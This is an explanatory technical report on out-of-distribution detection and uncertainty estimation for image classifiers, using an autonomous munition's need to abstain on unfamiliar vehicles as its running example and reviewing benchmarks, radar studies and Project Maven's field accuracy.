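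Both distance methods depend on the features the classifier has learned. If the classifier could learn to distinguish tanks from trucks without using the front of the vehicle, its features may contain little information about a harvester's cutting head, and the harvester's features may fall in the middle of a military cluster.

### Training with known outliers

Developers can also collect unfamiliar images and train the classifier to be unsure about them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this outlier exposure. The training loss has two parts:

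average of −log p(correct label) over familiar images + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ log pₖ over outliers

The first part of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is smallest when the classifier gives all K classes the same probability, and λ sets its weight. Hendrycks and colleagues used a λ of 0.5 for images. With three classes, an outlier with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 has a second part of 2.40 before weighting. If the scores are equal, the second part is 1.10, its lowest possible value. Training therefore pushes the scores for outliers together. The detector then uses softmax confidence as before.

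The outliers used in training don't have to match the ones the detector encounters later. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers, and it became better at flagging emojis and street-view letters. With detectors set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, outlier exposure reduced the average share of familiar images wrongly flagged from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10, and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100, which has more classes. Diversity among the outliers seems to matter, because a classifier trained with noise-distorted images as outliers memorized the noise and got no better at detecting anything else.

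Liu and colleagues also trained with outliers, but used the energy score in the loss. The loss increases when a familiar image's energy is above one limit or an outlier's energy is below another. For CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure in the same test.

Training with outliers can also make a classifier worse at recognizing the known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the natural photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of the known classes whose appearance had changed. Similarly, a munition trained this way would be more likely to stop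 at the harvester but less likely to recognize the tank in the snow.

Developers can also use outliers to train the extra "none of these" class mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, since they look more like porcupines. A munition trained with cars and cows as outliers could likewise fail to put bulldozers in the extra class.

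### Generative models and reconstruction

All the methods so far start from a classifier, which is not directly trained to learn what familiar images look like as a whole, whereas a generative model is. Several kinds of generative model compute an exact or approximate probability density p(x) for any image x, and training raises the density of the training images. The natural unfamiliarity score is −log p(x), so the detector flags images with low density under the model.

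Detecting unfamiliar inputs by their likelihood under a generative model can fail badly, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. The model rated the house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 test images. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46, where lower means more likely.

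Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three color channels, or 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.07 bits per value adds up to a large difference of about 3,300 bits per image. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. The problem does not always occur when the datasets are swapped, as a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely than house numbers.

An input can have a high density without resembling a typical example. Consider 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The point with the highest density has every value at 0, but a real sample almost never comes close to it because some of its values will almost certainly be far from 0. A detector based on density would still rate the all-zero point as more familiar than any real sample. Images whose pixel values vary less can receive high densities for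 a similar reason. For a restricted type of model, Nalisnick and colleagues show that the average and spread of the pixel values help explain why images of house numbers receive such high densities.

Li and colleagues object more generally that how likely an image is among familiar images doesn't determine how likely it is among unfamiliar ones, and that the best detector would compare the two. In their example, which uses single numbers instead of images, familiar values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centered far to the left would rank larger values as more unfamiliar and reach 0.92. Improving the model of familiar data can therefore make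 detection worse.

A related method, reconstruction, uses a network that compresses each image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. The unfamiliarity score is the rebuilding error, such as the sum of squared differences between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. If the network has trained only on familiar images, it should be worse at rebuilding unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a detector that uses reconstruction quality, and it beat softmax confidence on some tasks but not all. The weakness is that some images are easier to rebuild than others, whether or not they are familiar. A plain, smooth object may have a small error even if it is new, and a familiar tank may have a large one if it is covered in branches. A flexible network may also rebuild an unfamiliar harvester well, because a harvester has the same sorts of edges and shadows as a tank.

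### Detectors built on vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP are trained on very large numbers of captioned images. They convert images and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture of a tank and the words "a photo of a tank" end up close together. A developer can build a classifier from such a model by listing the class names, without any training images of the classes.

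For an image x and a label t, the model computes a similarity between −1 and 1, divides it by a small temperature, usually 0.01, and takes the exponential to get a(x, t). Like the softmax detector, maximum concept matching applies softmax across the known class names and uses the largest probability. It has the same weakness, because the probabilities of the known names must sum to 1.

A method called NegLabel adds a list of negative labels, which are names of things outside the known classes. It computes the share of the total similarity that belongs to the known names:

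s(x) = Σ a(x, known names) / [Σ a(x, known names) + Σ a(x, negative labels)]

The detector flags an image when the known names' combined share of the softmax is low. Suppose a picture of a harvester has similarities of 0.26 to "tank", 0.24 to "troop carrier" and 0.23 to "truck". Softmax over these three names alone gives "tank" 84%. If the negative list includes "combine harvester", with a similarity of 0.29, the three names' combined share drops to about 6% and the detector flags the image. If the only negative label is "teapot", with a similarity of 0.12, their combined share stays at almost 100% and the image passes.

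Detection performance depends heavily on the choice of negative labels. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, compared several lists on eight vision-language models, using images that are easy to confuse with the known classes. Without negative labels, the best FPR95 for each model averaged 77.8%. Adding 5,000 dictionary words chosen to be unlike the known names reduced it only to 74.6%. Names of 20 close relatives of each known class, generated with a language model, reduced it to 58.6%. The correct names of the unfamiliar objects, which no real system would have, reduced it to 13.8%.

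*Vision Also You Need* (2026) chooses labels in the opposite way. One language model suggests labels, a second that can also process images proposes outliers, and the system keeps the outlier label least like the original category. The paper does this for images very different from the known classes, where distant labels make more sense.

For the munition, developers could list bulldozers, harvesters, fire engines and many other vehicles without photographing them. That is an advantage, but somebody still has to think of the right names, which is the kind of problem OOD detection was supposed to avoid. The name of a vehicle that entered service last month may not have been in the model's training data.

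### Near and far OOD

Unfamiliar images are easier to detect when they look very different from familiar ones. OpenOOD, a widely used collection of tests for OOD detectors, therefore divides unfamiliar images into near and far OOD. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes near-OOD images as closer to the known classes in meaning or appearance. When the known classes come from CIFAR-10, the near set includes the similar classes of CIFAR-100, and the far set includes handwritten digits and textures.

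The boundary between near and far OOD is partly a matter of convention. ImageNet has too many varied classes for a simple split, so OpenOOD sets the boundary by how hard the images are to detect, according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Detectors therefore score lower on near OOD partly by definition. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds an "extreme" category for images from completely unrelated fields.

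Near OOD probably matters most for the munition. Its object detector passes on only vehicle-shaped regions, so most cows and trees should never reach the OOD detector. The objects that do reach it will mostly be harvesters, bulldozers and unfamiliar military vehicles.

### Current benchmark results

In some of the most recent work, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers trained to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The following results are for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers. For each set of images and each measure, they chose whichever detector did best.

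| Unfamiliar images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Textures | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These figures are optimistic because the best detector varied from set to set, and developers of a real system have to choose a detector before they know what inputs it will receive.

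Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k, a test set of 655 ImageNet images that people had mislabelled as known classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, that had been labelled an electric ray. Annotators checked each image and kept it only if they agreed on what it showed and no known class was visible. With this many images, the sampling error on FPR95 is less than 4 points, much smaller than the gap between this set and the others.

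These images fooled people, so they are harder than the average unfamiliar object. They also come from the same source as the familiar images, so a detector can't succeed just by noticing a different style of photograph. This makes the set a reasonable stand-in for a civilian vehicle that resembles a military one and is seen through the same camera. No detector did well on it. The best of the eight classifiers had an FPR95 of 64.4%. The best vision-language model with a realistic list of negative labels reached 51.2%, which means it would accept about half of the unfamiliar objects as familiar.

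Vision-language models aren't always better. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 18.2% on Textures but 60.9% on NINCO, where EVA02-L reached 16.9%. The underlying models differ, so this is not a clean comparison of the methods. But the gap between the paper's Textures (far-OOD) and NINCO (near-OOD) results suggests that, even for a recent detector, strong performance on far OOD is a poor predictor of performance on near OOD.

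Benchmark errors cause some bad results. Several older test sets of unfamiliar images, including Textures and SSB-hard, contain images that show a known class, so a detector that correctly accepts them gets a worse score. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD were designed to avoid this. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a different benchmark whose unfamiliar set included one of the classes used in training. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, much worse than guessing, to 0.911.

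### When OOD detection is learnable

A detector trained only on familiar data can't work against every possible kind of unfamiliar data. Whatever its threshold, it accepts some set of inputs, and that set must include most familiar inputs for the system to be useful. If all the unfamiliar inputs fall inside that set, the detector misses every one. More familiar data doesn't help, because it contains no information about where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

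In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call OOD detection learnable in a setting if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets close to the lowest achievable error for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data that the setting allows. They prove that OOD detection is not learnable when the setting places no restrictions on the data. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input could be either familiar or unfamiliar. They also prove that it is learnable in some narrower settings, under conditions on the data and on the range of functions the algorithm can choose from.

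Suppose 30% of harvesters are indistinguishable from troop carriers in long-range infrared images. No detector can flag those harvesters without also flagging the matching troop carriers. If such images make up much of the familiar data, the detector must either leave those harvesters unflagged or reject many valid targets. Changing the detector's formula would not solve this, though a better sensor or a closer pass might.

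The theorems mean that a detector can work on unfamiliar inputs only under some assumption about what those inputs will look like. A detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance, for example, assumes they will be far from the known clusters in the classifier's features. A developer should be able to say what their detector assumes. The theorems do not rule out detectors being useful in practice, since real unfamiliar objects are not chosen to defeat the detector unless an enemy chooses them.

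### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

In an extended version of a position paper for ICML, a machine learning conference, Li and colleagues argue that most current methods have a more basic flaw. A detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution from the training data. Detectors based on probabilities or raw scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to use, and those based on features measure whether the input has unusual features. Both often coincide with a difference in distribution, but not always.

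In one experiment, a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on these three classes. It had not needed to learn how cats differ from dogs, so when it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats. Using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Uncertainty about labels can also be high for familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier's uncertainty is justified. Li and colleagues tested whether detectors based on the classifier's scores could tell these photographs from unfamiliar ones, and found an AUROC of only about 0.6. They make the same criticism of ensembles and other estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

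To estimate the best result that any method using a model's features could achieve, researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector could be built this way. On ImageNet-OOD, the classifier had an error (1 minus the AUROC) of more than 5% even with features from the largest model tested, which had been trained on images from across the internet. Ordinary detectors did considerably worse. Much of the gap came from features that did not help distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the combinations that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

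The replies so far accept part of the argument. *Decodable but Not Detectable* calls its finding complementary, since a mistake in a benchmark can be fixed, unlike the limit Li and colleagues describe. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) offers a partial defense of feature-based methods, based on 21 detectors and 56 models. If a detector only picked up a classifier's difficulty with an image, it would confuse unfamiliar images with familiar ones that the classifier gets wrong. Softmax confidence had this problem, but NNGuide and GRAM, two detectors that use richer features, almost entirely avoided it. The paper concludes that such methods do more than detect the classifier's failures. This doesn't address the dog example, in which the features lacked the necessary information.

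The results from Rozumnyi and colleagues support a conclusion similar to Li's. Vision-language models could separate most of the difficult images once they were given the correct names, so their features did contain the differences. The detectors lacked information about which differences would matter, and Li and colleagues argue convincingly that there is no reason to expect a classifier trained on a few classes to provide it. Detectors that answer a substitute question can still give good results, and an FPR95 of 17% on NINCO is far better than having no detector, so "wrong question" is too strong a verdict on their usefulness. But the experiment with three classes is uncomfortably close to the case of a munition with four. Starting from a model trained on a much wider range of objects should help, and Li and colleagues agree that it generally does.

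They also urge developers to decide whether they want a system to detect a change or to cope with it. A classifier that still recognizes a tank in the snow has learned to ignore the snow, so its outputs should barely change when snow appears, and a detector based on those outputs will have little evidence of the change. Even a detector that reacts to a change may not show whether the classifier can cope with it. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) found that a nearest-neighbor detector's flags poorly predicted the classifier's accuracy on radar images.

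## How detectors and uncertainty estimates perform under real shift

A developer can try to make the classifier's own probabilities reflect what it has not learned, instead of adding a separate unfamiliarity score. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential learning are the best-known ways to do this. Researchers have tested them on shifts ranging from artificial fog to satellite images taken years after the training images. There are fewer public tests on military sensors, and most use radar.

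### Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential learning

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced a method in which an engineer trains several copies of a network from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. Training pushes the copies toward the same answers on the training images, but they may give different answers on other images, so disagreement is a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

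An engineer can measure the disagreement with entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The entropy of the averaged probabilities equals the average entropy of the individual networks plus a remainder, and the remainder measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose the munition carries four networks and sees two difficult vehicles:

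| Vehicle | What the networks compute | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armored ambulance on a troop carrier's hull | All four: 50% ambulance, 50% troop carrier | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Combine harvester | Two: 98% tank, 2% truck. Two: 2% tank, 98% truck | 0.693 | 0.098 | 0.595 |

The averaged confidence is 50% for both vehicles, so the munition holds fire on both. The last column separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because the networks disagree only about the harvester. But if the harvester's tracks lead all four networks to compute 98% for "tank", the ensemble makes the same confident error as a single network. An ensemble of four also needs about four times the memory and computing power, which is a real burden on a small aircraft.

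Monte Carlo dropout, from *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), imitates an ensemble with only one stored network. Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run each image through the network many times and average the results. The runs all use thinned-out versions of the same network, so their outputs tend to differ less than those of separately trained networks.

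Evidential learning estimates uncertainty in a single forward pass. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) replaces softmax with an output layer that gives each class k an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0. With K classes and S = Σ(eₖ + 1), the probability of class k is (eₖ + 1)/S and the uncertainty is K/S.

With three classes and evidence of 27 for "tank" and 0 for the others, S is 30, the probability of a tank is 93% and the uncertainty is 0.1. With no evidence for any class, each class has a probability of one third and the uncertainty is 1. With evidence of 27 for every class, each probability is again one third, but the uncertainty is 0.04. The method can therefore distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence, which softmax cannot do.

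Evidential deep learning detects unfamiliar images only if the network produces little evidence for them, but the network learned how much evidence to produce from familiar ones. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) show in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the epistemic uncertainty these methods learn persists even with unlimited training data, when true epistemic uncertainty should disappear. They suggest treating the methods as a kind of energy-based OOD detector.

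*Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a summary from the British and American defense research program DAIS, proposes evidential learning for target classifiers so that they can alert commanders when their answers are no longer reliable. It reports that accuracy rises when the system defers on highly uncertain inputs. But the tests used simulated and academic data, and DAIS acknowledges that suitable military datasets still have to be built.

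### Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 comparison

Much of the later research on uncertainty under shift builds on *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019). Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers with seven methods, including an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, then tested them without retraining on data shifted step by step further from the training set.

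They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images at five intensities. They rotated and moved handwritten digits by increasing amounts. For text, they trained on half the topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and tested on the other half. In advertising records, they replaced a growing share of the entries with random values.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, for every method tested. Good calibration on familiar data did not usually mean good calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling did well on familiar images and under slight shift, but was clearly worse than ensembles as the shift increased. Ensembles did best on most measures, and about five networks gave most of the benefit.

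These results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were small by current standards and trained from scratch, and some newer models are underconfident before any corruption is applied, which changes how corruption affects their calibration. Most of the shifts were also artificial. Adding fog to a photograph with software changes nothing else in it, but a weapon moved to a new theater encounters different weather, terrain, buildings and vehicles at once.

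### Naturally shifted data

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of datasets in which the shift arose naturally. In one of them, a classifier identifies the type of building or land use in a satellite image. It trains on images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onward. Average accuracy fell from about 60% on images from the training period to about 53% on the later ones. On the later images from Africa, the region where it did worst, accuracy was only about 32%. The global average alone would have hidden most of that failure, which matters for targeting because a weapon is used in one region at a time.

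In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested a range of uncertainty methods on WILDS. Ensembles, which combine several networks, generally improved both accuracy and calibration by a significant margin. This agrees with the 2019 results and with what Roschewitz and colleagues later found on medical and other images. The one exception was that ensembles did not give the usual benefit when the team adapted large pretrained language models.

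Deep ensembles do not consistently help on overhead imagery. Lehmann and colleagues tried them with their satellite and aerial image encoders. The ensembles made a large difference for some encoders and almost none for others, and they sometimes made results worse.

The most likely reason for the conflict is that the networks in some ensembles differ more than those in others. Networks trained from scratch can learn different features, while those adapted from the same pretrained model start with the same features and may keep most of them. Lehmann and colleagues kept each encoder fixed, so if cloud removes information from an encoder's features, every member of the ensemble loses it. Developers of targeting systems have few images of enemy vehicles and a strong incentive to start from a pretrained model, so their ensembles may contain less independent evidence than the number of networks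 suggests.

Researchers also dispute why ensembles help. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy and uncertainty estimates on shifted data, and that disagreement among the ensemble's networks added little of its own. If they are right, a developer who replaces one network with five gets roughly the same benefit as from one bigger network, and shouldn't expect the disagreement score to flag harvesters reliably.

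### Objects that an object detector never finds

All of these methods assume that the system already has an image region to classify, but an object detector has to find that region first. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Heim, 2022), a presentation of research at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, divides object detection into localization (finding where the objects are) and classification. Standard object detectors compute class probabilities for each object but give no obvious measure of uncertainty about its location.

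Heim's team added one. For each edge of the box around an object, their network estimates a position μ and a standard deviation σ. In its usual form, the training loss for an edge whose true position is x is

(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

If the estimate is 10 pixels off, the loss is 50 with a σ of 1 but only 2.8 with a σ of 10. If it is 1 pixel off, the loss is 0.5 with a σ of 1 and 2.3 with a σ of 10. The network therefore lowers its loss by giving a large σ to boxes it is likely to misplace. In preliminary results, uncertainty rose when objects overlapped or were partly hidden, and higher uncertainty was associated with more errors in both location and class.

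This helps with a truck half hidden behind a wall, but not with an object the detector never draws a box around. Ordinary training makes the detector more likely to miss unfamiliar objects. If the training images contain harvesters that nobody labelled, the detector learns to ignore them as background.

Researchers test detectors on unfamiliar objects by hiding some classes during training and counting how many objects of those classes the detector still finds. In *PROB*, Zohar, Wang and Yeung (2023) trained a detector on 20 classes of everyday objects and tested it on objects from 60 others. It found about 19% of these objects, compared with 7.5% for an earlier method. Later methods have raised this share.

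In combat, camouflage can have the same effect on familiar targets. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, and no published test supports it. But it suggests that performance on clearly visible vehicles is a poor predictor of the share of vehicles a weapon will find at the front.

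Detections can also be unstable. When the US military first used Project Maven's algorithms on drone video in Somalia, the algorithms assessed each frame separately and found an object in some frames but not in others. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the markings flickered so much that analysts soon stopped using them. A weapon that needs only one frame to pass its release rule would have many chances to make an error during a single approach.

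### Vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path into a detailed image. It works at night and through cloud. In these images, a vehicle appears as a pattern of bright points and shadows that changes considerably with the viewing angle. Much of the public research uses MSTAR, a US collection of real radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s. A newer collection, SAMPLE, pairs some MSTAR images with carefully matched simulations.

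Rainey and colleagues, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, trained on the simulated images because real ones are expensive to collect. Classifiers trained on clean simulations were only 11–26% accurate on a set of real images, so the team added heavy random noise to the simulations. With the best noise level, accuracy rose to 73–92%. They trained 50 networks this way, identical except for their random starting weights. Their OOD detector used nearest-neighbor distance, with a threshold set to flag about 1% of images like those in training.

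They examined four of the networks in detail. The ranges below cover these four:

| Test images | Number of images | Share flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicles with noise, as in training | 10,000 | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated vehicles without noise | 1,345 | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real vehicles from similar angles | 1,345 | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real vehicles from a steeper angle (two classes) | 114 | 82–96% | 26–81% |
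| Gray photographs of small objects | 7,200 | 100% | No correct label |
| Random noise | 7,200 | 100% | No correct label |

The detector flagged every image unrelated to vehicles. But it also flagged the clean simulations much more often than images of real vehicles from similar angles, even though all four networks were more accurate on the simulations. A weapon that relied on these flags would hold fire on many vehicles it could have identified correctly. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the detector is a poor guide to whether the classifier can identify an image correctly.

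That conclusion is sound for comparisons between sets of images. But within the set of real vehicles from similar angles, all four networks were less accurate on the images the detector flagged. The most accurate network made 172 errors on the 1,345 images, 96 of them on flagged images. Abstaining on every flagged image would have raised its accuracy from 87% on all the images to 92% on the rest, but it would also have given up 336 correct identifications. For the other three networks, between 23% and 47% of the errors were on flagged images.

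A detector can rank images within one kind of data reasonably well and still fail to show which kinds of data the classifier can handle. This explains part of the conflict between studies that find OOD detection useful and studies that don't. Ranking images helps a munition choose among the vehicles it sees in one afternoon, but a commander deciding whether to use the munition in a new region needs to know whether the classifier can handle the data there.

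The steeper angle also made accuracy vary widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Across the 50 networks, average accuracy per class on those images ranged from about 11% to 96%. On real vehicles from similar angles, the range was only 70% to 87%. A developer who trained one network and tested it at the familiar angle would have had almost no warning of how it would behave at the steeper one. A deep ensemble is meant to detect disagreement that wide, but Rainey and colleagues did not test their 50 networks as an ensemble.

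Their experiment changed the angle and source of the images but did not include new classes of military vehicle. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) tested new classes by training a classifier on seven of MSTAR's ten classes, chosen at random in each round, and using the other three as unfamiliar vehicles. The classifier was trained on a small number of labelled images per class. As that number grew, detection of the three held-out classes, measured by AUROC, improved significantly, but detection of other kinds of unfamiliar input stayed about the same.

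The held-out classes are near OOD, so this test is the closest of these to the munition's problem. The result suggests that a classifier must recognize its own classes reliably before it can detect a vehicle that differs slightly from them. If an army has only a few images of a new enemy vehicle, its classifier will probably be worse both at recognizing that vehicle and at distinguishing it from others.

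A network trained on simulated vehicles pasted into real backgrounds may learn to detect traces of the pasting instead of the vehicles. To check for this, *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) pastes a simulated house and a simulated tree into MSTAR backgrounds, with 21 views of each, and tests whether the detector mistakes them for targets. More studies should include a check like this, although one house and one tree are a tiny sample of what a village contains.

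The test conditions differed from those on a battlefield, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would. A standard MSTAR image shows a single vehicle, already located and centered, against an open background. Nobody in these experiments hid the vehicles or placed decoys, and there were no wrecks or farm machines beside them. The steep-angle test had only 114 images from two classes. Rainey and colleagues also used some of the real images to choose the noise level, so their accuracy on that set is slightly inflated.

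### Radar targets in clutter

In other radar research, the unfamiliar input is the target. A ship's radar receives echoes from waves, known as clutter, along with electronic noise. A system can learn what clutter looks like and flag any echo that doesn't fit.

Rouzoumka, Terreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders*, did this with the reconstruction method described earlier. They trained a network on simulated clutter and noise without targets, so an echo with a target should be harder for it to rebuild. They used separate target-free data to set the threshold so that 1% of empty echoes would cause a false alarm.

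Whether the network beat the standard formulas depended on the clutter:

- In bell-shaped (Gaussian) clutter with electronic noise, it matched the matched filter, a classical detector that is optimal there when the statistics of the clutter are known. It beat detectors that had to estimate those statistics.
- In spikier clutter without electronic noise, it did worse on weak targets than classical detectors designed for such clutter, though the gap narrowed as targets got stronger.
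- In spikier clutter with electronic noise, where no optimal formula is known, it beat the classical detectors that had to estimate the clutter's statistics.

The network was most useful where the classical formulas' assumptions failed. In *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) then tested a new network on real recordings of the sea. This network also uses the phase of each echo, which carries information about motion. It detected more targets than the classical methods at the same false-alarm rate, especially when each echo was first normalized using its neighbors. Combining it with a classical detector made the results more robust in very spiky clutter.

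*GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to high-resolution SAR images, using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on everyday scenes. The method flips, rotates or shifts an image and checks whether the model's output changes in the matching way. The output was less consistent for targets than for the background, and the paper reports strong separation between the two.

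These results are encouraging for finding objects at sea, and the second study is more realistic than most because it uses real sea recordings. They aren't a safeguard for a weapon, because a flag means only that something other than waves is present, which could be a fishing boat or a missile boat. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also high in practice, since a radar that checks 10,000 empty cells per scan would flag about 100 of them. A weapon would need a classifier with its own way of abstaining to sort through the flags.

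### Project Maven

Some of the few public accuracy figures from military use come from Project Maven. It began in 2017 as a US effort to find objects in drone video and grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence and helps people select targets. Although Maven isn't an autonomous weapon, its image recognition is subject to the same kinds of shift.

Maven's 2024 figures showed about 60% accuracy overall and less than 30% in bad conditions. Human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, according to Air Force Times. These numbers are more than two years old, and developers have since retrained the algorithms.

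In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Manson, who covers the US military for Bloomberg and wrote a book about Maven, said the system's accuracy fell when it moved between regions. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert scored 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, scores fell to between 10% and 30%, and the algorithms could not recognize tanks or objects in snow, or distinguish an intact tank from one that had lost its turret.

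The algorithms' performance began to recover after the US military collected satellite images of the Russian column advancing on Kyiv and had the algorithms retrained. Retraining required images of the new conditions, which arrived only after the war had begun. Until then, an autonomous weapon with the same algorithms would have depended on its ability to abstain.

These figures are hard to compare because they may measure different things. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, says that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. That is the share of detections that were false, whereas "accuracy" may refer to the share of real objects the system identified. A system that correctly marks 60 of 100 tanks and also marks 90 other things as tanks has found 60% of the tanks, but 60% of its detections are wrong.

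The comparison with human analysts is also uncertain. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test the algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% figure may come from a later or narrower test, but Air Force Times doesn't explain how it was measured. For a system that is supposed to abstain, the most useful thing to know would be whether its confidence fell when it was used in the Philippines or Ukraine. Nobody outside the program can tell, because none of the public figures includes Maven's confidence.

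No newer overall accuracy figure appears to be public, even though Maven's use has spread. The US Marine Corps made it available to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The most recent information concerns ships. In 2023, the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and the resulting algorithms have recognized a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration. Manson said accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. On a drone boat with one camera, a splash of seawater on the lens could make the algorithm lose track of a ship.

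Putting such algorithms on weapons has been harder still. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the autonomous drones the US was developing. Poor recognition was one reason, along with late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting software to many different drones.

She also described an argument for using imperfect algorithms at sea. If commercial ships have had time to leave an area, an algorithm may only need to detect that something is there, even if it can't identify the ship. This replaces recognition with an assumption about who is present. If that assumption were wrong, OOD detection would be of little help, because the system would be attacking objects it had not identified.

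Some dangerous shifts do not show up in the image, as with the captured tank described earlier. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile struck a school in Minab, Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died. The building had once been inside a military compound. According to CNN's sources, cited by Air Force Times, preliminary findings suggested the target coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Former military officials blamed people and outdated data, not AI.

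### Large multimodal models

A large multimodal model, which takes both images and text, isn't limited to a fixed list of labels. It could identify a harvester as a harvester, or answer that it cannot identify the vehicle, but broad knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will do so when it should.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of this in text, gave 20 language models questions from 20 datasets. These included questions that a good model should decline to answer definitively because the answer is unknown, information is missing or a premise is false. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training had concentrated. Carefully written instructions helped but did not solve the problem.

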